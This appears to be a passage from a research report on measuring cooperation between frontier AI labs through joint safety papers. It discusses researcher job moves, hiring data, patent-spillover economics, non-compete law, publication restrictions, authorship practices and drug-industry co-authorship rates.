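A lab can also gain a rival's knowledge by hiring its researchers. Jan Leike worked on learning from human preferences at DeepMind, used the same approach to train language models at OpenAI, and then went to Anthropic. Job moves like his can spread a method without any joint paper. They also distort the count of joint papers, because two companies can appear to have cooperated when an author only changed jobs.

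### How a job move can look like cooperation

Research often takes months to appear in print. If an author changes jobs in the meantime and lists the new employer, a project that one lab paid for looks like joint work by two. For example, Leike had left OpenAI by the time its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders came out. If he had listed Anthropic, the paper would have counted as cross-lab, although the research was OpenAI's own.

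Former colleagues also continue to write papers together. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, two of the three senior authors on the 2025 monitoring paper, had both worked at DeepMind, where they co-wrote an interpretability paper published in 2023. They probably exchanged ideas across company lines in 2025, but they already knew each other from DeepMind, so neither lab had to approach the other to bring them together.

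The same effect may partly explain why authors with several affiliations were so prominent in the network of 200 safety papers.

### One paper at four dates

Online profiles usually show where researchers work now, so taking affiliations from them instead of from the papers gives a result that depends on when someone looked. The table shows how affiliations changed for the six researchers who wrote the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The first column gives their affiliations from the byline, and the others show where they worked later.

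| Author | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2021 | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Google Brain | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | SourceCred | SourceCred | No lab known |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute |
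| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Stanford | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley and Transluce |
| **Cross-lab pairs** | 3, Google–OpenAI | 3, Google–OpenAI | 2, OpenAI–Anthropic | 0 |

SourceCred is an open-source software project that Mané helped start, and Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI models. Christiano's last entry dates from 2024 and Schulman's from 2025, so either may have changed employers since.

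The totals for 2016 and 2018 are equal, but only one pair, Olah and Schulman, appears in both. Amodei and Olah were colleagues when they began the paper, yet they count as a link between rivals in the 2018 column. Olah joined OpenAI later that year, which put four of the six authors at one company and left no cross-lab pairs. By 2021 the paper appears to link OpenAI with Anthropic, which did not exist when the authors wrote it. The last column has two cross-lab pairs if Thinking Machines Lab counts as a frontier lab, and none otherwise.

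One person's affiliation can change the count for a larger paper too. Daniel Kokotajlo signed the 2023 paper as an OpenAI employee and the 2025 paper as a member of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Listing him under the AI Futures Project on both papers would cut the 2023 paper's cross-lab pairs from 32 to 21. Listing him under OpenAI on both would raise the 2025 paper's total from 151 to 167. Listing Tomek Korbak, a first author of the 2025 paper, under OpenAI would have the same effect on that total. He signed the paper under the UK AI Security Institute and later worked at OpenAI for a time.

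### How many researchers move

These errors would matter little if researchers rarely changed jobs. The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. Nolan (2026) reported them in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In August 2026 Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nearly two in five therefore went to one of the other two frontier labs. Zeki also compared the number of people each company hired with the number it lost:

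| Company | People hired for each one who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

Google DeepMind was also losing some of the expertise its rivals most wanted. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. Staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including better offers elsewhere and low morale. Zeki's researchers suspected that tighter publication rules had also contributed.

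Zeki counted 29 named authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 had since left the company. Three of the 29, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. With 16 authors still at Google DeepMind, a database of current employers would show 48 links (3 × 16) between the two companies. That is 50% more than for the whole 2023 safety paper, even though Anthropic had no part in AlphaFold2.

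SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found a similar pattern a year earlier. According to Fortune (2025), engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

### What the commercial data leave out

Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed people who say little about their work online. Others may update their profiles months after they move. Zeki also included "members of technical staff", a title that some labs give to people in quite different jobs, and excluded managers and executives, who may know the most about a lab's plans.

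The hiring ratios are also a weaker measure of loyalty than they seem, because they depend heavily on growth. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, but one grows by 20% and the other by 150%. The first has to hire three people for each one who leaves, and the second sixteen, although their employees are equally likely to leave. Zeki reported that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind, so growth probably explains much of the gap between their ratios. The ratios also cover different periods. Google DeepMind's latest is for a quarter that had not ended when Nolan published it, while the other companies' are for 2025.

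Zeki gave the data exclusively to Fortune, and Google DeepMind did not comment on them. Zeki and SignalFire agree on the direction of movement, which makes it more credible that Anthropic was gaining researchers from its rivals. But neither set of published figures separates safety researchers from other staff, and a lab could lose many engineers to a competitor without losing anyone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

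### What happens when inventors move

Economists faced the same problem when they used patents to trace knowledge. A patent cites earlier inventions, so a citation from one company to another may indicate a spillover. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used citations to test whether spillovers stay local. Companies in one industry often cluster in the same place, which would produce many local citations even if nobody learned from their neighbours. The three economists therefore matched each citing patent with a control patent that had the same technology class and application date but did not cite the same invention. They also excluded a company's citations of its own patents.

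Citing patents were up to twice as likely as control patents to come from the same state as the patent they cited, and up to six times as likely to come from the same metropolitan area. The test could not show how the knowledge spread. Strangers might have shared it at a conference, or an engineer might have taken it to a new job.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, analysed citations to important semiconductor patents by region and used the names on patents to track when major inventors changed firms. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, where engineers often moved between nearby companies. Almeida and Kogut concluded that these moves helped carry knowledge between firms.

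Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, studied how much knowledge flows back to a place after an inventor moves away. They estimated that inventors there cited the mover's new work about 50% more than they would have if the mover had never lived there. They attributed the difference to lasting relationships, since the mover no longer lived nearby. However, a large part of the effect came through institutional links, so it may be weaker between former colleagues at rival labs.

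The old employer can gain as well. It loses the researcher's skills, but friends and former colleagues can pass on knowledge in both directions. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010) found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. This effect was stronger between distant firms than between neighbouring ones, which have other ways to learn from each other. By analogy, Google DeepMind's London office might learn more from a researcher who leaves for San Francisco than OpenAI would from one who moves to another San Francisco company.

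In their Italian study, *"Cross-Firm" Inventors and Social Networks*, Stefano Breschi and Francesco Lissoni (2005) asked how much of the apparent spillover remains after allowing for people who change employers. They used data on 21,526 inventors and 26,898 applications to the European Patent Office between 1978 and 1999, and gave each pair of patents from different companies a social distance. The distance is 0 if the same person worked on both patents, and 1 if someone on the first had worked with someone on the second for a third patent. Longer chains of co-inventors give larger distances, and some pairs have no connection.

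They then repeated the 1993 test, first removing personal self-citations, in which an inventor cites their own earlier patent from another company. This left no local effect for cities and provinces. A regional effect remained, but it shrank considerably when they also accounted for social ties.

Their later work on American inventors produced similar results. In *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2009) studied patents in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry, and found that proximity had a much smaller effect on who cited whom once they accounted for inventors' job moves and the resulting networks of co-inventors. An earlier version of this research, *Mobility of inventors and the geography of knowledge spillovers* (2006), found that people who patented at several companies contributed to citations both by citing themselves and by connecting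 their colleagues. In *The geography of knowledge spillovers*, Lissoni (2010) also reported that these networks carry knowledge to inventors' previous locations as well as their present ones, which is consistent with the findings of Agrawal and colleagues.

Patents on chips and drugs are an imperfect guide to AI safety research, which appears mostly in papers. Still, OpenAI's use of the 2016 research agenda resembles a personal self-citation, because Amodei brought the work with him from Google.

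### California's ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses in employment contracts since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is about an hour's drive away. A researcher at one of these labs can therefore leave and start at another the next week.

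The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where employers could enforce them. His argument fits Almeida and Kogut's finding, but their study cannot separate the law's effect from that of other regional features, such as the number of rival employers within driving distance.

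Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Fortune listed strict non-competes among the methods AI companies used to keep elite researchers. A delay of six months or a year can make a researcher's knowledge much less useful to a new employer, because AI methods change quickly. Local non-compete law therefore affects both how many researchers move and how much useful knowledge they bring with them.

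Californian employers can still sue over trade secrets. A researcher may take general skills to a rival but not confidential code or documents. Much of what a researcher knows lies between the two, such as which failed experiments are not worth repeating. Former employers have difficulty proving that someone used such knowledge.

The ban also makes joint papers harder to interpret. Where people change jobs easily, more of them will move between starting a paper and publishing it, and more will have former colleagues at rival companies. Labs in California could therefore seem to have more links with rivals than equally cooperative labs elsewhere.

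### A correction for job moves

Breschi and Lissoni's method suggests a way to correct the count of cross-lab pairs:

1. Date each affiliation by when the author did the work. Footnotes and acknowledgements sometimes say this. Otherwise, use the author's employer a few months before the first public version.
2. Check each cross-lab pair's careers and flag the pair if both authors had worked for the same employer before the project began.
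3. Report the total with and without the flagged pairs.

The second step can use a broad or a narrow rule. The broad rule flags two people who ever worked for the same employer, even if one left before the other arrived. The narrow rule flags them only if they had worked there together. The table applies both rules to the cross-lab papers, and treats Google Brain and DeepMind as one employer under the broad rule.

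| Paper | Pairs on the byline | Pairs by date of the work | Left after the broad rule | Left after the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, research agenda | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017, human preferences | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 2023, extreme risks | 32 | 32 | 28 | 30 |
| 2025, monitoring | 151 | 151 | 136 | 147 |
| 2026, automated research | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are upper limits because they account only for job changes that are easy to confirm from public career information. A full check of every author's employment would probably flag more pairs.

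Tom Brown listed Google Brain as his affiliation but had done the work at OpenAI, and counting him under OpenAI changes the 2017 total. The broad rule then removes the three pairs that link Amodei with the DeepMind authors, because Amodei had worked at Google Brain. The narrow rule keeps these pairs because he had not worked with those three authors there.

Jade Leung of OpenAI had worked with two of her coauthors on the 2023 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, at GovAI when it was part of the University of Oxford. Both rules flag those two pairs. The broad rule also pairs Jack Clark of Anthropic with Leung and with Kokotajlo because Clark had once worked at OpenAI, although he apparently left before either of them joined. These last two pairs are the paper's only links between OpenAI and Anthropic.

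All 15 pairs that the broad rule flags on the 2025 paper include Mikulik, who had worked at DeepMind, or Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked at Anthropic. The narrow rule removes only the four Google DeepMind authors with whom Mikulik had published while he worked there: Shah, Nanda, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg.

The correction makes little difference to the totals for the large papers, since most pairs on a long byline have no shared history. It is most useful for lead and senior authors, who are the most likely to have worked closely together and are few enough that their careers are much quicker to check. One of the three pairs of senior authors on the 2025 paper consists of former colleagues, as does one of the two cross-lab pairs on the 2026 paper. The 2026 pair, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, were both at OpenAI until Clark left to help found Anthropic.

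The flags should cover only jobs that came before the project. Amodei joined Schulman's employer a month after the 2016 paper appeared, so a rule that ignored dates would wrongly remove their pair. In such a case the joint work may even have helped cause the move, since writing a paper lets both sides find out whether they would like to work together.

No correction can account for people who stop publishing. Breschi and Lissoni noted that they had probably underestimated job moves, because an inventor who files no patent after changing companies does not appear to have moved. Likewise, publication records miss a safety researcher's move to a lab if the researcher publishes nothing there, even if the lab uses everything that person knows.

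### Job moves as spillovers

Excluding former colleagues makes sense for finding out whether companies agreed to share knowledge, but less so for finding out whether knowledge reached a rival, because hiring is one of the main ways it does. On this view, the spillover happens when a researcher changes jobs, and the joint paper is evidence of it. The studies of chip engineers support this view, since they suggest that engineers take knowledge to their new employers and that some of it returns to the old ones.

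Breschi and Lissoni were more cautious about calling this a spillover, since a company that hires an expert pays for what the expert knows. Suppose a lab spends $20 million on a safety method, and a rival hires one of the researchers who developed it. If the rival pays $3 million more than it would for an equally skilled person who did not know the method, it pays far less than the method cost, and the money goes to the researcher, not to the lab that funded the work. Most of the transfer therefore counts as a spillover. If rivals bid the researcher's pay up to the full value of the method, the researcher gets the benefit and the new employer gains little.

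How much knowledge spills over also depends on what happens after the move. Breschi and Lissoni pointed out that there seems to be no way to tell how much knowledge remains the private asset of inventors and how much spreads through the companies that employ them. If a researcher trains a new team, the knowledge stays at the lab when they move again, but a researcher who works alone may take most of it with them.

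Hiring records have one advantage over joint papers in that they show which way researchers moved. Zeki's and SignalFire's figures suggest that in recent years more knowledge moved from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. It is unclear whether much of that knowledge concerned safety. The knowledge Leike took with him did, but outsiders can follow his work only because he kept publishing.

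## What the labs still publish

A count of joint papers includes only what companies let their researchers publish, and some companies now allow less than they used to. When a lab tightens its review, the published record changes even if rival labs work together as much as before.

### Tighter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and stopped others altogether.

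The rules were strictest for papers that might help competitors, such as those with sensitive details of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Other refusals had more to do with the company's image. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked papers on other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile.

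A paper about a flaw in a rival's model is an unusually direct safety spillover, because the rival can fix the flaw without having done the research to find it. Google DeepMind could also have passed the same knowledge to OpenAI in a private warning, but then there would have been no paper to count.

One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some researchers left because of the rules. Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, after which teams working on Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams.

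Google DeepMind's safety researchers kept publishing. In 2025 they released their negative results on sparse autoencoders, their prompt for scoring how readable a model's reasoning is, and the tools in Gemma Scope 2. The lab's publication rules therefore left room for safety work, but nobody outside the company knows how many safety papers its reviewers stopped. Lennart Finke, who counted the labs' publications, wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish (Finke 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*).

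Delay also matters because rivals tested most of the new ideas about sparse autoencoders within six months of publication, so a six-month embargo would have at least doubled the wait for most of them. An embargo can also look like a fall in output, even if the lab eventually publishes everything. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and begins to hold half of them for six months. It publishes 90 papers in the first year instead of 120, and 120 again in the second.

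### OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders know less about the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers. Over the previous decade, companies had recruited academics by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor linked the change to the release of ChatGPT, which turned research results into commercial secrets.

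A reader who commented on Finke's count similarly wrote that frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models, but that many are still good about publishing safety work, even when it has commercial value. If that is right, publication review at these labs depends more on a paper's subject than on a general policy of secrecy.

The two companies' disclosures in 2026 also varied by subject. Anthropic published figures on the automation of its research but redacted METR's report, and OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Most of these disclosures appeared in blog posts and system cards, which a count of papers would miss.

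### Four counts that do not match

Several researchers have counted what AI companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares safety papers from companies and universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the three frontier labs' papers by topic. Finke used the publication lists on the labs' websites. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked at AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. China Science Daily (2026) reported their results in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

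| Count | Companies | Period | Company output counted | Result over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Three frontier labs, Meta and Microsoft | January 2020 to March 2025 | 383 safety and reliability papers | More papers on alignment and testing |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three frontier labs | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 technical safety papers | One total for the whole period |
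| Finke | Three frontier labs | 2016 to 2025 | 378 posts and papers on all subjects | Safety's share up at OpenAI, slightly up at Google DeepMind, down at Anthropic |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 317 unicorns | 1998 to 2025 | 2,077 papers on all subjects | No separate figure for safety |

Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "alignment", then had a language model check the matches. They used fractional counting, which reduced the companies' 383 safety papers to 255 because people at other organisations wrote part of them. By that count, safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

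The total number of generative AI papers appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Work on alignment and testing sped up over the same years. A lab can therefore publish less overall but more on safety.

Secrecy is only one possible reason for the overall drop. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less, and universities don't have commercial models like Gemini to protect. The database that Strauss and colleagues used may have been slow to add recent papers, and it leaves out papers that appear only on company websites. They added those papers for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Google DeepMind, so their figures would exaggerate Google DeepMind's decline if it began publishing some of its research only on its own site.

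Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition, covering only technical work on building systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Of their 80 papers, 31 were about better ways of training on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and 9 tested models for dangerous abilities. They found none on controlling a model that its developer does not trust. An error in their code had caused an earlier version of the study to miss relevant papers, which shows how easily a collection this small can change.

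They warned that published papers are a biased sample of the labs' work. They wrote that interpretability research is fairly unproblematic to publish, but that some research on attacks is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it how to defeat a model's defences. Research that makes models both safer and more capable could help a competitor. Some researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper. The 19 interpretability papers and nine papers on safety tests may therefore reflect what labs can comfortably release as much as how they divide their effort.

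Of these, only Finke's count suggests a decline in safety work at a frontier lab. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. The share of safety research fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke suggested that Anthropic's product teams had become more vocal, which would lower the share even if the amount of safety research had not fallen. A reader pointed out that he had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which holds many of its safety posts. The three labs' uncertainty ranges also overlap or nearly overlap.

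The same problem can make a lab look better. If a company stops publishing research on building stronger models but keeps publishing on safety, safety's share of its publications rises without any extra safety work. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its share of safety research regardless of how careful it is.

The unicorn study has the bleakest findings. Ioannidis and colleagues counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had no such papers. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations in the collection, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The study excluded Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company, and did not track blog posts or technical reports, where OpenAI and Anthropic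 publish much of their research.

None of the four sources shows that the frontier labs together published fewer safety papers. Strauss and colleagues came closest to measuring this and found growth in the main areas, but their data stop a few days before the Financial Times described Google DeepMind's new rules. Finke's data run to the end of 2025, but he measured shares rather than amounts.

These studies are also hard to combine with a count of joint papers. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if its first author worked at one of the labs or if a lab posted it on its website. Under the first test, the 2023 paper on extreme risks belongs to Google DeepMind alone. The 2025 paper on monitoring and the 2026 paper on automated research would belong to no lab, since their first authors worked elsewhere. A total of this kind may therefore leave out some joint papers, so dividing the number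 of joint papers by it may not give their true share.

Strauss and colleagues noticed "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities. This is consistent with the labs' low centrality in the network of 200 safety papers.

### Published papers became more open

While companies grew more secretive, papers at major AI conferences became easier to reproduce. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

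They also estimated what share of the papers other researchers could reproduce. A small earlier study had reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of fifteen that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% shared only data, so about 64% of all papers would be reproducible (0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33). The estimate for 2014 is 28%. Both estimates are rough because the earlier study tested so few papers.

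A rival can use a reproducible paper more easily than one without code, so a paper may now produce a larger spillover than one did ten years ago. But the measure is lenient, since a paper qualifies as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset, and partial code counts as much as complete code. OpenAI's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders would probably qualify as having open code, although the company did not release the autoencoder it had trained on GPT-4.

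The share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. From 2018 onwards, industry papers were better documented than purely academic ones by most of the study's measures. Coakley and colleagues suggest the two trends may be connected. The research that companies now send to conferences may be mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, written by people with academic habits who want to share their code. Industry papers would then look more open because the secret work was no longer in the sample.

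However, the number of conference papers grew tenfold over the period, so industry's smaller share does not necessarily mean that companies published fewer papers. Companies also publish work outside conferences.

### How secrecy can look like cooperation

The labs' decisions about what to publish also affect the share of papers that are joint. Suppose the labs publish 20 joint safety papers and 180 solo ones in a year, so 10% are joint. If they then tighten their publication rules, and solo papers fall to 90 while joint papers stay at 20, the joint share rises to 18%. Someone who looked only at the percentage would conclude that cooperation had nearly doubled, although the labs were working together no more than before.

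The distortion is worse if companies review some kinds of paper less strictly. A position paper contains no unpublished results, so a company has little reason to block it. An experimental paper may reveal how a model works or how badly it did on a test. A joint experimental paper also needs approval from both companies. If each approves half of all experimental papers, and they decide independently, only a quarter of the joint ones are published.

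The table assumes that the labs write the same 200 papers before and after the change, and that every position paper passes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solo position papers | 20 | 20 |
| Solo experimental papers | 160 | 80 |
| Joint position papers | 16 | 16 |
| Joint experimental papers | 4 | 1 |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers | 10% | 15% |
| Position papers as a share of joint papers | 80% | 94% |

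In this example, the joint share rises and joint work seems to turn into signing statements, although what the researchers do has not changed. The three missing papers on joint experiments are the ones most likely to have contained a spillover.

Comparing papers of the same kind removes part of the error. Joint papers make up 44% of position papers both before and after the change, which correctly shows that collaboration on them did not change. Among experimental papers, the joint share falls from 2.4% to 1.2% because joint papers had to pass two reviews. So even a careful count would suggest that the labs were running fewer joint experiments, when they were only publishing fewer.

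OpenAI and DeepMind published joint experiments in 2017 and 2018, but the prominent cross-lab papers of 2023, 2025 and 2026 are all position papers. The labs may have stopped running experiments together once they had products to protect, or they may run some and keep the results private. The joint safety work that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 has produced no known paper.

The exception, the 2025 report on tracing features, also fits the pattern. It contained new experiments by people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it was about interpretability, the subject that Delaney and colleagues considered easy to publish.

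To tell whether the labs are cooperating less or publishing less, outsiders would need to know how many joint projects the labs started and how many papers their reviewers refused. A lab could release those two numbers without revealing anything about the research.

### What appears outside papers

Labs rarely publish some kinds of safety work. In their collection, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers in products that millions of people use. If one lab copied a rival's filter, there would probably be no sign of it in the research literature. They also found that only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The companies have the records needed to study these subjects, including users' conversations and reports of failures,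 but publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits.

Other documents fill part of the gap. System cards are the most useful for tracing tests, because a test usually has a name and known authors. When Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report results on LinuxArena, a reader can tell that they use the same test and find out who built it. The cards still don't explain how each lab came to choose that test.

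The 2025 paper on monitoring recommended that labs put their results in system cards. Strauss and colleagues do not count system cards, so a lab that followed this recommendation exactly would add nothing to their total.

A risk report, in which a company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, may show that the company relies on a method to protect a model people are using, whereas a research paper shows only that it has tried the method. But companies write risk reports to defend a decision and have no particular reason to mention that a safeguard came from a competitor, so readers have to recognise the borrowed method themselves. Safety frameworks have the same weakness, and the footnotes in which OpenAI credited Anthropic and Meta are valuable partly because few policies contain anything like them.

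Blog posts appear faster than papers and include things that journals rarely print, such as the failed experiments in Google DeepMind's interpretability updates. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told China Science Daily that start-ups prefer posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on the work.

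Usefulness to rivals is a reasonable test for spillovers. A blog post with working code can help a rival more than a peer-reviewed paper without it. Posts are harder to use as a historical record, though, because companies can edit or remove them, and many posts do not list who did the work.

Outside reviewers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute see things that the labs would not publish on their own. A reviewer that works with several labs can notice when two of them have adopted the same practice, and may carry ideas between them, as ARC Evals seems to have done with safety frameworks in 2023. But the labs can limit what these reviewers make public, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

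Each of these documents reveals more than a joint paper about what changed inside a lab, but less about who talked to whom. To trace one method, a reader has to combine a paper that describes the idea, a system card that reports the test, and a risk report that covers its use. Even then, some details may be missing because a company considered them too valuable or too embarrassing to release.

### Companies and AI models as authors

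A byline is useful for counting only if it names the people who did the work, and in 2026 some of the labs' papers stopped naming them. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to be there at the end.

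Fortnow accepted this for that paper but thought a published version should list everyone who worked on the model. He compared it to the ATLAS experiment's paper on the Higgs boson, which has the collaboration's name at the top and nearly three thousand authors at the end. A reader of his blog added that Anthropic had just announced its own solution, with its model Claude as an author.

When OpenAI released ten further results in mathematics and computer science, it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system had entirely generated would misrepresent how the proof came about. Its staff had prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, which quotes the statement, objects that this position conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in the field.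 The association accepts only identifiable people as authors and does not currently permit collective authorship.

Most publishers also refuse to list AI tools as authors, because software cannot take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks mathematicians to refuse authorship to AI systems too, according to The Next Web. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

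Four theoretical physicists found a way around such rules in February 2026. They listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" the company's model, which they had used extensively, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*. A database would record four links between OpenAI and the physicists, although OpenAI's main contribution was a product that anyone could pay to use. If researchers at Anthropic credited a Google model this way, they would create a cross-lab pair without necessarily speaking to anyone at Google. Fortnow's rule would avoid this, because he thinks a model becomes a tool once a company releases it, and people who use it should disclose that but need not add its makers as authors.

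These examples come from mathematics and physics, and the prominent joint safety papers still name their authors. If the practice spreads to safety research, outsiders won't be able to check whether the authors used to be colleagues, or whether they train models or write about policy. Pair counts would also lose most of their meaning. Suppose two labs each assign 500 people to a joint safety project. The paper would have one cross-lab pair if they sign as companies and 250,000 if they list everyone, as ATLAS does.

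## Joint papers between rival drug companies and rival chip makers

AI labs have published few joint safety papers, all in the past decade. Drug companies and chip makers have competed through research for much longer, so their history helps show what is normal between rivals. About 3% of large drug companies' papers have authors from two or more of these companies. No comparable figure seems to exist for chip makers. Rivals in both industries have also paid for large shared projects, which are hard to detect from bylines.

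### How often rival drug companies write together

Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues (2013), in *Big Pharma, little science?*, collected 160,841 papers that staff at 15 of the largest European and American drug companies published between 1995 and 2009. They were studying whether the companies were doing less research of their own and did not report how many papers came from two rivals, but their totals allow an estimate. A paper by Pfizer and Merck is counted in both companies' totals but only once in the whole collection, so joint papers make the sum of the companies' totals larger than the number of papers.

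| Companies | Sum of company totals | Different papers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight European | 86,287 | 84,863 | 1,424 (1.7%) |
| Seven American | 79,669 | 78,194 | 1,475 (1.9%) |
| All fifteen | 165,956 | 160,841 | 5,115 (3.2%) |

If every joint paper involved exactly two of the companies, there were 5,115 of them, or 3.2% of the total. Any papers by three or more companies would lower that number. Rafols and colleagues put the double counting among European firms at about 2.5%, more than the 1.7% in the table, so these figures are approximate.

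In 1998, 62% of the 15 companies' papers had an outside collaborator, and by 2009 the share was 72%. Most of these collaborators were public research organisations. Only about one collaborative paper in twenty included another of the 15 companies.

The estimate may be too low because Rafols and colleagues credited each paper to the company that later owned the laboratory. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham were rivals until they merged in 2000, but a joint paper from 1998 would count as GlaxoSmithKline's alone. Counting AI papers by current owner would likewise hide any early joint work by Google Brain and DeepMind.

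At the drug industry's rate of 3.2%, two or three of the 80 technical safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted would be joint. Each frontier lab also has only two rivals to write with, compared with 14 for each drug company. A handful of joint papers is therefore not a sign that AI labs are unusually isolated.

The totals do not show what the drug companies' joint papers contained. The collection includes letters and reviews as well as research articles, so some of the joint papers may have required no more shared work than an AI position paper.

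The 15 companies published 9% less over the period, while the number of papers in the journals they used most grew by 16%. Secrecy is only one possible reason, as the companies also closed laboratories after mergers and paid outsiders to do more of their research. Their partners increasingly led the joint work too. In papers with outside collaborators, the share with a company scientist as first author fell from 43% in 1998 to 35% in 2009. The AI papers of 2025 and 2026 also had first authors from outside the labs.

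### Papers with universities and other companies

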